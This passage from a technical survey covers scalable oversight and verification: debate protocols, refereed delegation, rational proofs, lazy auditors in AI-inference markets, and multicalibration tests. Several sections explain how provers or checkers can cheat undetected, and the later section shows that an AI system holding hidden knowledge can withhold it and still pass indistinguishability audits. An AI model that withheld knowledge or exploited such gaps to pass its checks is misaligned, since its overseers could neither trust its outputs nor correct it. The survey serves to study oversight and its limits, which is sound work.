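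If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it. The shared random number prevents Alice from choosing the outcomes herself. If she could, she might pick the most favourable one at every step, and the whole run would be very unlikely even though each outcome was plausible by itself. Each player supplies a number without seeing the other's, so the sum is random as long as one player is honest.

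Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure is to collect the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Alice leaves out one study and states that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob stops the debate there. The judge asks a group of raters only whether that study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them say it does.

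The judge can't detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, so many of them together might change the result. For example, a procedure might return "yes" only if all 1,000 of its judgements are "yes". If each judgement is certain to be "yes", so is the result. If each has a 99.9% probability of being "yes", the result is "yes" only 37% of the time. Alice could therefore push this procedure towards a false result with undetectable errors of a tenth of a percentage point.

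The Lipschitz condition excludes such procedures. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each human judgement by at most a small amount changes the probability of the final result by at most *K* times that amount. For the procedure that needs 1,000 judgements of "yes", *K* is about 1,000. For a procedure that follows the majority of 1,000 judgements, *K* depends on how much people agree. If at least 90% of people always give the same answer, no small change in the probabilities can reverse the result, and *K* is about 2. If people are almost evenly split, *K* is about 25.

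The number of queries grows with *K*², so the theorem saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. For 1,000 judgements, the square root is about 32, so the evenly split case is close to the limit. Ideally, *K* stays constant as the procedure gets longer.

If the procedure would output "yes" at least two thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it would output "yes" at most one third of the time, a dishonest Alice facing an honest Bob wins with probability at most 2/5. Raising the judge's accuracy from 60% to 99% by majority vote would take well over 100 debates.

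The constants that the table leaves out are large. With *K* = 1, the judge in the protocol as written collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question, which no company could afford. The theorem guarantees only that this number doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. A looser margin would reduce the number greatly, since about a thousand answers are enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have verified a slightly different version in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and they advise readers to trust the constants in that version.

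### The price of writing everything out

All of these results express the computation needed in terms of *T*, the length of the argument when written in enough detail for a person to check. In the code example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice compared with recursive debate, in which the author would explain only the parts the critic asks about.

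A human-checkable version of an argument could be far longer than the original, even if the increase is only polynomial. Human judgement is a kind of computation, and computer scientists generally expect that any reasonable kind of computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial increase in running time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this but notes that the polynomial could be *n*^100, which is more than 10^30 steps even when *n* = 2. An AI system might have taken its shortcut from its entire training data, and an argument for people might then have to be as long as the data. The honest player would still need an amount of computation close to *T*, but *T* would be too large to be practical.

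When the procedure checks a solution that Alice proposes, such as a plan along with reasons why it will work, the theorems count the honest players' computation only after someone has given them a correct solution. The theorems don't measure how hard it is to find one, so they still hold for a problem whose solutions are easy to check but infeasible to find.

The players must also predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this may assume the players are more capable than they are. They leave open whether roughly correct predictions would be enough, and what happens if people answer some of the judge's questions wrongly. The theorem allows people's answers to vary, but this doesn't settle the second question, because the theorem treats their average answer as the truth.

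### Refereed delegation

Cryptographers had earlier worked out a similar scheme for a client with a small computer who rents time on a large one and wants to know whether the result is right. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), the client sends the same program to several servers. If their results differ, a referee works out which to accept, and the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The client can be the referee, because the referee has very little to do.

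Suppose that two servers run a program of 2^20 steps, or about a million, and report different results. They started from the same state, so there must be a first step after which their states differ. The referee finds it by bisection:

1. The referee asks both servers for a fingerprint of the machine's state at the halfway point. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from the state.
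2. If the fingerprints match, the servers first differ somewhere in the second half. If they don't, the servers first differ in the first half.
3. The referee repeats this on the half in question.
4. After 20 bisections, a single step is left. The servers agree on the state before it and disagree about the state after it.
5. The referee runs that one step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

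With 32-byte fingerprints, the servers send about 1,300 bytes during the search. A program of a billion steps would take 30 bisections instead of 20.

This looks much like the halving debate, except that the referee chooses the half. The honest server only has to report its own states, which it knows from running the program, and the referee finds the other server's mistake by comparing fingerprints. Alice can't obfuscate here, because the disputed claims are all about states that the honest server has computed. The honest server has to run the program once, and rerun some of it if it didn't save its states along the way.

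The fingerprints are safe only if the cheater's computation is limited, whereas doubly-efficient debate protects the judge even from a cheater with unlimited time. A server with unlimited computation could find two different states with the same fingerprint, report one during the search, and show the referee the other at the end. For some highly parallel programs, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a protocol that needs only one round and doesn't assume such a limit. All known one-round protocols for a single server rely on limits to the server's computation, so competition between servers helps here too.

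*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training neural networks. Two companies train the same model on the same data and save checkpoints. If the final models differ, the referee narrows the dispute to a single training step and then to a single operation within it, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. Running this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

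Hashing a large model after every step would take too long, so the companies save only a few checkpoints and rerun a stretch of training if it is disputed. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training, and the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100, they repeat about 1% but need a few terabytes.

The total computation is at least twice that of training the model once, since two companies do the work, but less than ten times. A cryptographic proof from a single company would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task. However, the guarantee from competing servers fails if all of them are dishonest, because the referee then exposes all but one and accepts a wrong result from the last.

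Honest servers must also produce exactly the same results, and in practice they often don't. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest companies could therefore get different models, and the referee would reject one of them. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes all hardware perform operations in the same order. Using it made training and running a model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower on one common chip.

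There is no such library for human judgement. Two honest debaters may predict slightly different answers from the same person, so doubly-efficient debate needs margins of error and the Lipschitz condition. Refereed delegation also requires a program that all sides accept as the definition of the right answer. A client who asks whether a proposed law would have bad side effects has no such program to send to the servers.

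## Paying a prover for correct answers

Refereed delegation works only if at least one server is honest. A judge with a single prover can instead set payments so that a correct answer earns the most on average. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced this approach. It assumes a prover that maximizes its expected payment, rather than one that is honest or malicious. The judge accepts the prover's answer without checking it.

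### Scoring rules that reward the truth

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment once the outcome is known. For example, the forecaster states a probability *q* of rain, and the payment depends on *q* and on whether it rains. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability *p* earns strictly more on average by reporting *p* than by reporting any other probability.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. For example, a rule could count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and pay $1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the true probability of rain is 60%, an honest forecast earns 52 cents on average, but a forecast of 100% earns 60 cents.

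The quadratic rule, or Brier's rule, squares the distance. If *b* is the outcome, the payment is 1 − (*b* − *q*)². The outcome is 1 with probability *p*, so the average payment is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero if *q* = *p* and otherwise lowers the payment by *e*², where *e* is the error in the report, so the rule is strictly proper. (Azar and Micali's payments are twice as large, which doesn't change the best report.) A logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, so it is unsuitable for a judge with a fixed budget.

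### Counting with a single test

Suppose the judge wants to know how many assignments satisfy a logical formula with 20 true-or-false variables. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible assignments.

1. The prover reports a number *y*.
2. The judge picks an assignment by tossing 20 coins and tests whether it satisfies the formula.
3. The judge treats *y*/2^20 as a forecast that the test will succeed, and pays by the quadratic rule.

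The test succeeds with a probability equal to the true count divided by 2^20, so the prover earns the most on average by reporting the exact count. If a quarter of the assignments satisfy the formula, an honest prover gets about 44 cents when the test succeeds and 94 cents when it fails, or 81 cents on average. One test gives the judge almost no evidence about whether the count is right, so the judge relies entirely on the prover's wish to earn more.

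An honest prover does no computation beyond finding the count, because it doesn't have to justify its answer. The judge evaluates the formula only once. The same method covers every problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when each solution is easy to check. Ordinary one-message proofs cover only problems in NP or MA.

Rational proofs with a constant number of rounds cover exactly the counting hierarchy, in which what is counted may depend on other counts. With polynomially many rounds they cover PSPACE, as debate does. In a longer exchange, a prover might lie early to raise its later payments. Azar and Micali prevent this by making the later payments so small that their total is less than the smallest loss from an early lie.

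### The prover that guesses

A prover that miscounts by one assignment is off by 2^−20, so it loses 2^−40 of a dollar, about a trillionth. The utility gap is the smallest reward that a prover can lose by giving a wrong answer. A prover that loses no utility by computing will answer correctly for any gap, however small. But if computing lowers its utility, as in Halpern and Pass's games, a prover may do better to guess.

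Suppose each test of an assignment costs the prover a millionth of a cent, and a quarter of the assignments satisfy the formula.

| Prover's method | Average payment | Cost of tests | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 1,048,576 assignments | $0.8125 | $0.0105 | $0.8020 |
| Estimate from 1,000 random assignments | $0.8123 | $0.00001 | $0.8123 |
| Report one half without testing | $0.7500 | $0 | $0.7500 |

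The prover earns a cent more by estimating than by doing the full count, although the estimate is wrong about 97% of the time. The judge would have to offer up to $11 billion to make a miscount of one assignment cost the prover even a cent.

Azar and Micali note that the prover need not care about money and could be any process that produces the output with the highest expected reward. One could see training an AI system as an attempt to build such a process. Rewards in training are only numbers, so they can be scaled up without spending more money, but this also scales up their random variation and so doesn't make small differences easier to detect. In the example, the payment is either 44 or 94 cents, depending on the test. Detecting a difference of a trillionth of a dollar between two average payments would take more than 10^22 independent payments.

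### Questions with a larger gap

One solution is to ask questions on which even the smallest error noticeably reduces the prover's payment. Azar and Micali proposed such "super-efficient" rational proofs in 2013, and Azar's *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (2014) describes them in full. The simplest case is a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if at least *k* of its *n* inputs are 1. The prover reports how many inputs are 1, and the judge looks at one random input and pays by the quadratic rule. Miscounting by one lowers the prover's expected payment by 1/*n*², which is a millionth of the maximum payment if there are 1,000 inputs.

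That may still be expensive. If reading an input costs the prover a millionth of a cent, an honest count of 1,000 inputs costs a thousandth of a cent. The judge must offer about $10 for the prover to lose that much on every wrong count.

In a circuit with several layers of threshold gates, the last gate's inputs are the outputs of other gates, which the judge can't read directly. The judge picks one of those gates at random and asks the prover about it in the same way, until the judge reaches a bit of the original question. The prover could lie about a lower gate to make its report on a higher one look accurate, so the judge pays much less for the higher report. With *d* layers, the budget grows as *n*^(2*d*). Three layers of gates with 1,000 inputs each would require a budget of roughly 10^18 times the loss the judge wants to guarantee.

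For circuits of fixed depth, the judge's time grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Azar proves that proofs with this fast a judge, a polynomial budget and a fixed number of rounds exist for exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰, where a simple program can describe the circuits. These problems include adding, multiplying and sorting numbers.

For all problems in P, Azar has the prover write out the output of every gate in the circuit, as in cross-examination. There is no critic to point to a faulty gate, so the judge checks one gate at random and pays the prover $1,000 if that gate's output follows from its inputs. A wrong answer requires at least one faulty gate, so in a circuit of a million gates it lowers the prover's average payment by at least a tenth of a cent.

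A similar method can settle whether a formula has any satisfying assignment, even if the answer is no. The prover sends an assignment that satisfies as many of the formula's clauses as possible, along with the number of clauses it satisfies. The judge pays if a randomly chosen clause is satisfied, and adds a much smaller quadratic payment for the reported number. If even the best assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied, the formula has no satisfying assignment. Azar extends this to every problem that a polynomial-time program can solve by asking a batch of NP questions at once, with the prover sending only one message. However, an honest prover may need exponential time to find the best assignment, and a polynomial budget can't compensate it for that work. Exact counting still requires an exponential budget, under standard assumptions.

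### Rational arguments

A circuit with many layers requires many rounds. The judge can't avoid this by announcing its random choices in advance, because the prover could then compute correctly only the gates the judge will inspect. In 2014, Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald showed how to use a single round if the prover's computation is limited. The judge encrypts its choices, and the prover computes its replies without learning those choices. A prover with unlimited computation could break the encryption, so the researchers call these protocols rational arguments instead of proofs.

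Their result covers NC¹, the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, and the judge's time grows more slowly than the length of the question. *Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to all of P, but Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro consider the encryption it uses too demanding to be practical. Their paper, *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (2024), gives a protocol for P that ordinary hardware can run. The prover's time grows as *T* log *T* for a computation of *T* steps, but the number of messages grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

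One of the tools they use is a check that Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, had applied to circuits whose gates have two inputs:

1. The prover states the circuit's output and the two inputs to the last gate.
2. The judge checks that they fit together, then picks one of the two inputs by tossing a coin.
3. The prover states the two inputs to the gate that produced it, and they continue until they reach the original question.

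If a gate's stated output is false but fits its stated inputs, at least one of those inputs must also be false. A judge who picks one of the two inputs at random therefore has at least an even chance of picking a false one at each gate. With 10 layers, the judge catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. This is much like the halving debate, with a coin flip in place of Bob. Random choice is enough here because the checks only need to make lying unprofitable on average, whereas Bob must win reliably.

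Because of this weaker requirement, the judge doesn't need to read the whole question. Suppose the question is whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so no ordinary proof can convince a judge that leaves most of the bits unread. A paid prover can still have a reason to be truthful, because the bits the judge does read might expose a lie.

Campanelli and colleagues show that rational proofs for NP can't have both messages much shorter than the solution and a noticeable gap between the rewards for honest and dishonest provers. If the prover has limited computation, they can use encryption to at least reward it for knowing a solution when one exists.

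### Payment in proportion to effort

Even a large utility gap may not be enough to keep a prover honest if the prover can choose how many questions to answer. Campanelli and Gennaro show that quick wrong answers can earn more than slow correct ones. Under the quadratic rule, for example, a prover that reports one half earns 75 cents whatever the truth is. In the time an honest prover takes to answer one question for at most $1, a guesser can answer two and earn $1.50. Multiplying all the payments by 100 would leave the guesser ahead by the same proportion.

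Sequential composability is a stricter requirement. If a prover spends no more total effort on any number of questions than one honest answer takes, its total reward must not exceed the reward for one honest answer by more than a small allowance. This holds if the fraction of the honest reward that a prover collects is never larger than the fraction of the honest effort it spends, so that a tenth of the work earns at most about a tenth of the payment.

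Paying only if a randomly chosen gate passes the check meets this requirement when writing down the gates takes the prover effort. A prover that fills in a tenth of the record then gets paid at most a tenth of the time. But if computing takes effort and writing doesn't, the prover could fill in the whole record with zeros, which would pass the check at every AND and OR gate. Campanelli and Gennaro therefore discuss a further assumption, that a prover that does only a fraction of the work gets the right answer with probability roughly equal to that fraction. This is hard to guarantee for any particular question, since the prover may already know the answer.

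Campanelli and Gennaro's 2015 protocol covers some circuits of bounded depth. In later work, they give sequentially composable protocols for polynomial-time computations with limited memory. If the memory grows more slowly than the length of the question, so does the judge's time.

### Several provers

The judge can widen the gap by questioning several provers separately. Unlike debaters, these provers cooperate to maximise their total payment, but they can't communicate with each other. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) uses this to check claims about a table too large to send. One prover answers several questions about the table, and another answers just one of them. If their answers to that question differ, they pay a fine of 1. Otherwise they receive at most 2/11 under the quadratic rule. If the judge detects an inconsistency only one time in six, the provers still lose money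 on average, so they do better to answer consistently.

Ordinary multi-prover proofs also give a payment scheme with a large gap between the expected pay for right and wrong answers. In such a proof, honest provers convince the judge of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no provers can convince it of a false one with probability above 1/3. Suppose the provers get 50 cents for answering "no", or $1 for answering "yes" if they convince the judge. On average, answering "yes" earns honest provers at least about 67 cents if the true answer is yes, and earns any provers at most about 33 cents if it is no. A wrong answer therefore reduces their expected pay by at least about 17 cents, however long the question is.

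This scheme covers NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, and also the same problems with yes and no swapped. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) studies how much a judge can do in logarithmic time while keeping the prover's loss for a wrong answer large. In the paper, a utility gap of *u* means a loss of at least 1/*u*, so a larger *u* is a weaker incentive. A large loss deters a prover from guessing only if it exceeds the cost of finding the answer, which is enormous for the hardest problems in NEXP.

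### When checking does not pay

All these schemes rely on a judge that draws its tests at random and pays what it owes. A judge that pays with its own money has a reason to cheat. In the counting example, it owes 44 cents if the assignment it draws satisfies the formula and 94 cents if not, so it could search for a satisfying assignment and claim to have drawn it at random. *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) presents a three-message scheme for judges that try to reduce the prover's reward.

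A judge may also be tempted to skip the test, a problem called the verifier's dilemma. If provers rarely cheat, checking their work costs money and almost never finds anything, but if nobody checks, provers can profit by cheating. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that adjusting payments can't solve this problem when the checker reports only its verdict. Suppose some set of payments made it an equilibrium for everyone to be honest. Because the prover would be honest, every check would end in "Success". A checker could then report "Success" without looking, collect the same payment and save the cost of checking, so honesty would not be its best reply.

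Suppose a correct computation costs the prover $1, cheating is free, and a cheater who gets caught loses $100 in fees and deposit. A check costs $1, and the bounty for catching a cheater is $50. In equilibrium, provers cheat on 2% of jobs and checkers check 1% of all jobs, so clients accept wrong results on almost 2% of jobs. Doubling only the penalty would lead checkers to check half as often, since less checking would be needed to deter provers, and provers would cheat as often as before. Doubling the bounty would halve the rate of cheating.

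Designers of blockchain services, which let strangers sell computation to each other, have had to deal with this problem. Taking a prover's deposit after a successful challenge deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds what cheating saves. With a deposit of $100 and a 0.5% chance of a challenge, cheating loses 50 cents on average and may save $1. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) is therefore wrong to claim that truth-telling is strictly dominant as long as there is some chance of a challenge and a successful challenge costs the prover its deposit. The chance of a challenge also depends on how often checkers expect to find errors.

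A bounty may not reach an honest checker. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) considers a cheater who opens a second account and challenges itself. If only one challenger can win the forfeited deposit, the cheater may get its own money back. The paper finds that good incentives are generally easier to design when several challengers can win. For example, if four honest challengers and the cheater's second account split a $100 deposit equally, the cheater loses $80, although it could recover more by opening more accounts.

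### Audits and deposits for AI services

Another option is to pay for checks whether or not they find anything. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for selling the output of AI models, includes "light audits", in which a few randomly selected machines rerun a result. Usage fees can pay for these audits, so there is some chance of inspection even when nobody suspects fraud. If someone formally disputes a result, a larger committee reruns it, and the seller loses its deposit if the results don't match. However, an auditor paid for reporting a match can still save money by reporting one without running anything.

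*VeriLLM* (2025) deals with lazy auditors by requiring each one to run the model and publish a fingerprint of the numbers it computed. The auditor learns which of those numbers it must reveal only after publishing the fingerprint. An auditor that skipped the computation will almost certainly reveal the wrong numbers and lose its deposit. The proof in *It Takes Two* doesn't apply here, because payment depends on more than the word "Success". Two auditors could still secretly share one computation.

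*It Takes Two* instead proposes scoring each checker's report against another checker's, so nobody needs to know the true answer. The scoring works only if one checker's finding helps predict the other's. If every honest check ends in "Success", lazy checkers who report "Success" without checking will agree perfectly too.

Random checks are more effective when the prover's work divides into stages that a checker can test separately. *SEDULity* (2025) analyses this for training machine-learning models. Suppose a job pays $100 and costs the prover $80, spread evenly over its stages, and a checker tests one stage at random. A prover that skips 10% of the stages saves $8 but has a 10% chance of losing the $100 fee, an average loss of $10, so it earns more by doing all the work, even without a deposit. In a variant that plants flags for checkers to find, a test may expose a skipped stage only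 half the time. The average loss from skipping then falls to $5, and the prover earns more by doing all the work only if it also risks losing a deposit of more than $60.

*TAO* (2025) requires deposits from both the seller of a neural network's output and anyone who challenges it, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits money. The challenger's deposit discourages frivolous disputes. *TAO* distinguishes low-cost cheating, such as running a smaller model, from targeted cheating, in which the seller makes small changes to the computation to get a particular wrong output. It relies on penalties to deter low-cost cheating and, for targeted cheating, on experiments in which an effective attack costs far more than the fee for the job. That comparison leaves out what the seller might gain from the wrong output, which could be much more than the fee if the output decides a loan or approves code.

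## Predictions that a bounded checker cannot tell from the truth

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the true probability, but some questions are too hard for any player to answer. Even when Bob can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, he can give each of Alice's claims a probability, so debate theorists need a standard for when such probabilities are good enough. They took one from research on the fairness of risk scores. Forecasts meet this standard if a checker with limited computation can't tell outcomes generated from them apart from real outcomes.

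### Calibration in overlapping groups

Suppose a hospital forecasts how likely each of 400 patients is to return within a month. It cares about patients over 65 and patients who attend a certain clinic, and the two groups overlap. The table compares three sets of forecasts with what happens.

| Patients (100 of each kind) | Share who return | Calibrated only | Multiaccurate only | Multicalibrated |
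|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, attend the clinic | 80% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Older, do not attend | 40% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Younger, attend the clinic | 40% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Younger, do not attend | 0% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

Forecasts are calibrated if, among the patients who receive the same forecast, the share who return equals that forecast. A forecast of 40% for everyone is calibrated, because 160 of the 400 patients return. But 60% of the older patients return and only 20% of the younger ones, so the forecast is wrong for both groups.

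Multiaccuracy requires the average forecast in every group to match the share who return. Forecasts of 90% and 30% average 60% for the older patients, which matches the share who return, and the same holds for the clinic's patients. But these forecasts aren't calibrated, because 40% of the patients given a 30% forecast actually return.

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a given collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and proved that for any collection of large groups, some multicalibrated predictor is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

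The multicalibration error ε measures how far forecasts fall short. For each group and forecast value, the error is the gap between the forecast and the true rate, times the share of all patients who are in the group and received that forecast. A group's total error is the sum over all forecast values, and ε is the largest total for any group. If everyone gets 40%, older patients make up half of the total and the gap is 20 points, then ε is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

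Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that the hospital can't correct each group just once, because the groups overlap. Suppose it starts with a forecast of 40% for everyone, then raises older patients to 60% and lowers younger ones to 20%. The clinic's patients now have an average forecast of 40%, but 60% of them return. If the hospital raises their forecasts by 20 points, the average for older patients becomes 70%, which is 10 points too high. Still, each correction has brought the forecasts closer to the truth, so it makes sense to keep correcting them.

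### Outcome indistinguishability

In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues turned this kind of requirement into a test. A checker receives a patient's record and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of a coin toss weighted by the forecast. The checker then accepts or rejects. Its advantage is the difference between its chances of accepting in the two cases. Forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a class of checkers if no checker in the class has an advantage above some small tolerance δ.

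For example, a checker might accept if the patient is older and returns. It accepts 30% of the real cases, since half the patients are older and 60% of those return. If outcomes are instead drawn from a forecast that gives every patient a 40% chance of returning, it accepts 20%, so its advantage is 0.1.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program's forecasts with one of four levels of access. In the table, *s* is the size of the checkers' circuits, *q* is the number of forecasts a checker may request and *d* is the length of a patient's record. The last column leaves out constant factors, and its last entry is for checkers of polynomial size.

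| Access | What the board sees | Matching notion | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The record and the outcome | Multiaccuracy | *s*/δ² |
| Sample | Also the forecast for that patient | Multicalibration | *s*/δ² |
| Oracle | Also forecasts for any other patients it asks about | None of these | *s* × *q*^O(1/δ²) |
| Code | Also the program's code | None of these | *d*^(2^O(1/δ²)) |

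Sample access matters because it lets a checker look at one forecast value at a time. With the multiaccurate forecasts, a checker that accepts when the forecast is 30% and the patient returned would accept 20% of the real cases and 15% of the predicted ones. A checker that sees only whether a patient is older, or only whether the patient attends the clinic, would find nothing wrong.

None of the sizes in the last column depends on how complicated the truth is, so a predictor only has to be complicated enough to pass its checkers' tests.

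### Building forecasts by correcting them

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a construction of this kind to supply the estimator's probabilities in prover-estimator debate. Let *Z* be the set of possible outcomes and |*Z*| its size. For a patient who either returns or doesn't, |*Z*| is 2, and for three yes-or-no claims taken together, it is 8. Each checker receives the forecast and outputs a number between −1 and 1.

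1. Give every outcome the same probability in every case.
2. Look for a checker whose advantage is at least δ. If there is none, stop.
3. If that checker gives real outcomes higher verdicts on average than predicted ones, add a small multiple of its verdict to the probability of each outcome. If it gives them lower verdicts, subtract the same amount. This is a gradient step.
4. The new numbers may be negative or may not add up to 1. Replace them with the nearest valid set of probabilities, which is called projection.
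5. Go back to step 2.

In the hospital example, every patient starts with a predicted 50% chance of returning. A checker that accepts younger patients who returned accepts 10% of the real cases and 25% of the predicted ones. With a step of 0.05, the predicted probability that a younger patient returns falls to 45%, while the probability of not returning stays at 50%. The two sum to 95%, so projection adds 2.5 points to each, which gives 47.5% and 52.5%.

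To see why the corrections come to an end, measure the distance between the forecasts and the truth. For each case, add up the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, then average over all cases. With equal probabilities at the start, this distance is below 1. A step of size η changes it by at most

−2ηδ + η²|*Z*|.

The first term is the progress towards the truth, which is at least this large because the checker's advantage is at least δ. The second term allows for overshooting, because each step can move each of the |*Z*| probabilities by up to η. With η = δ/|*Z*|, the distance falls by at least δ²/|*Z*| with each correction. Projection never increases the distance, because the truth is a valid set of probabilities. The distance can't fall below zero, so there are fewer than |*Z*|/δ² corrections. For δ = 0.1, there are at most 200 corrections with two outcomes and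 800 with eight.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the steps shrink over time and get the same bound, up to a constant factor, from a standard theorem about regret. The loss in each round is the advantage of the checker found in that round. The truth would have zero loss, so low regret means the average advantage must fall and can't stay above δ for long.

The finished predictor lists the checkers that were found and the direction of each correction. Given a new case, it starts with equal probabilities and applies the corrections in order. Each correction runs a checker once for every outcome and does a similar amount of arithmetic, so the circuit has size O(|*Z*|²/δ²). With δ = 0.1, the predictor runs checkers at most 400 times for two outcomes and 6,400 times for eight.

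A 2022 algorithm by Dwork and others produces circuits whose size grows in proportion to |*Z*| and also with the logarithm of the number of checkers. If the checkers are neural networks, that logarithm can be as large as the number of weights in a network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this factor, but their circuits grow with the square of |*Z*|. This tradeoff makes sense when there are few outcomes and many possible checkers.

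Step 2 needs real outcomes to compare with the predicted ones, although the finished predictor runs without them. A hospital can get these outcomes from the records of past patients. In a debate about hard questions, the true answers may be unavailable, and then the procedure proves only that a small predictor exists, without giving a way to build it.

Ordinary training may sometimes produce a multicalibrated predictor. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) recounts a 2024 result that neural networks with the lowest squared error possible for their size are automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. This is encouraging for hospitals, but measuring the squared error also requires true answers, and training may not reach the minimum.

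### Wrong every time and still undetected

Suppose that each question is an encrypted message, and the predictor must give the probability that it says "yes" rather than "no". Half of the messages say "yes", and the predictor always answers 50%. The true probability is either 0 or 100%, so every forecast is off by 50 points. But if the encryption is secure, no feasible checker without the key can tell the real answers from coin tosses, so the predictor passes. Dwork and colleagues describe such a case in general terms and argue that a forecast of one half reflects the best understanding of it that feasible computation allows.

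This can reasonably be called honest, because the predictor claims no knowledge that a feasible test could show it lacks. If it gave "yes" a 90% probability every time, a checker that accepted every "yes" would accept 50% of the real answers and 90% of those drawn from the predictions. Obfuscated arguments rely on false confidence, which this standard penalises even when nobody can say which answers are wrong. Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor that meets this standard to a scientific hypothesis that even the most sceptical scientist can't refute by observation, given the same limits on computation.

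The objection to such a prediction is that a stronger checker may easily refute it. A checker with the key could accept only answers that match the messages. It would then accept every real answer but a coin toss only half the time, an advantage of 0.5. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their results make it possible to learn an incorrect model whose errors efficient inspection can't detect.

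Oversight faces a more serious problem if the predictor has the key. A player that can read every message but still answers 50% passes the test, just like a player that can't read them. The test therefore detects overconfident forecasts, but not a forecaster that withholds what it knows. That may be enough for a player that is really uncertain, but it is a weak standard for an AI system that knows more than its checkers.

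The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so a predictor can meet it while being completely wrong about a small group. Suppose a simple rule could identify 1% of patients, all of whom return, and the predictor gives each of them a 0% chance of returning. Even a checker made to look for those patients has an advantage of only 0.01, so the predictor passes if the tolerance is 0.05.

Giving the checker more access to the predictor can make the test much harder to pass. Dwork and colleagues construct questions at several levels of difficulty, where the answer to each question above the lowest level follows from the answers to several questions one level down. The checker can work out the lowest-level answers itself, so the predictor must get nearly all of them right. The checker can then query the predictor for those answers and use them to check the next level, and so on to the top.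 A predictor that passes must therefore be right on almost all the questions, even though the checker does little work at each level.

One version of the proof uses the problem of counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. If the known methods for counting cliques are close to the best possible, passing the test takes about as much computation as finding the truth. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the program instead of seeing only its past predictions. But queries don't always help, as in the encryption example, where the predictor would return 50% for every query.

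### How large the predictor must be

With sample access, the construction gives a predictor that is larger than the checkers and grows in proportion to their size. Dwork and Tankala discuss three earlier arguments that seemed to show this was unavoidable. One starts with a fixed predictor size and a truth slightly too complex for any predictor of that size to approximate. A somewhat larger checker can then catch the predictor by computing the true answer and comparing it with the outcome it receives.

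Dwork and Tankala avoid these arguments by fixing the truth first and letting the predictor's size depend on it. Their "supersimulator" is a predictor that fools checkers much larger than itself. To see why one exists, suppose a small predictor of size *s* is tested against every checker of size up to *s*^100. If a checker can tell its predictions from the truth, a correction brings the predictor closer to the truth but makes it much larger. The corrected predictor is then tested against checkers of size up to the 100th power of its new size. Each correction reduces the distance to the truth by at least a fixed amount, so only a limited number are possible, and the process ends with a predictor that no checker in its range can tell from the truth.

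For questions of *n* bits and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that this happens by size *n*^(10^300). This bound is polynomial in *n*, but far too large to be informative about real systems. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), which replaces the earlier paper, notes that the idea was already implicit in the 2020 construction for checkers that can read the predictor's code.

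This weakens the hope that a larger checker will expose a wrong predictor, since a judge who upgrades from checkers of size *s* to size *s*^100 may learn nothing new. But the theorem doesn't guarantee such a predictor for every *s*. If a regulator fixes the size of its checkers in advance, there may be no smaller predictor that fools them.

### Data and computation for an audit

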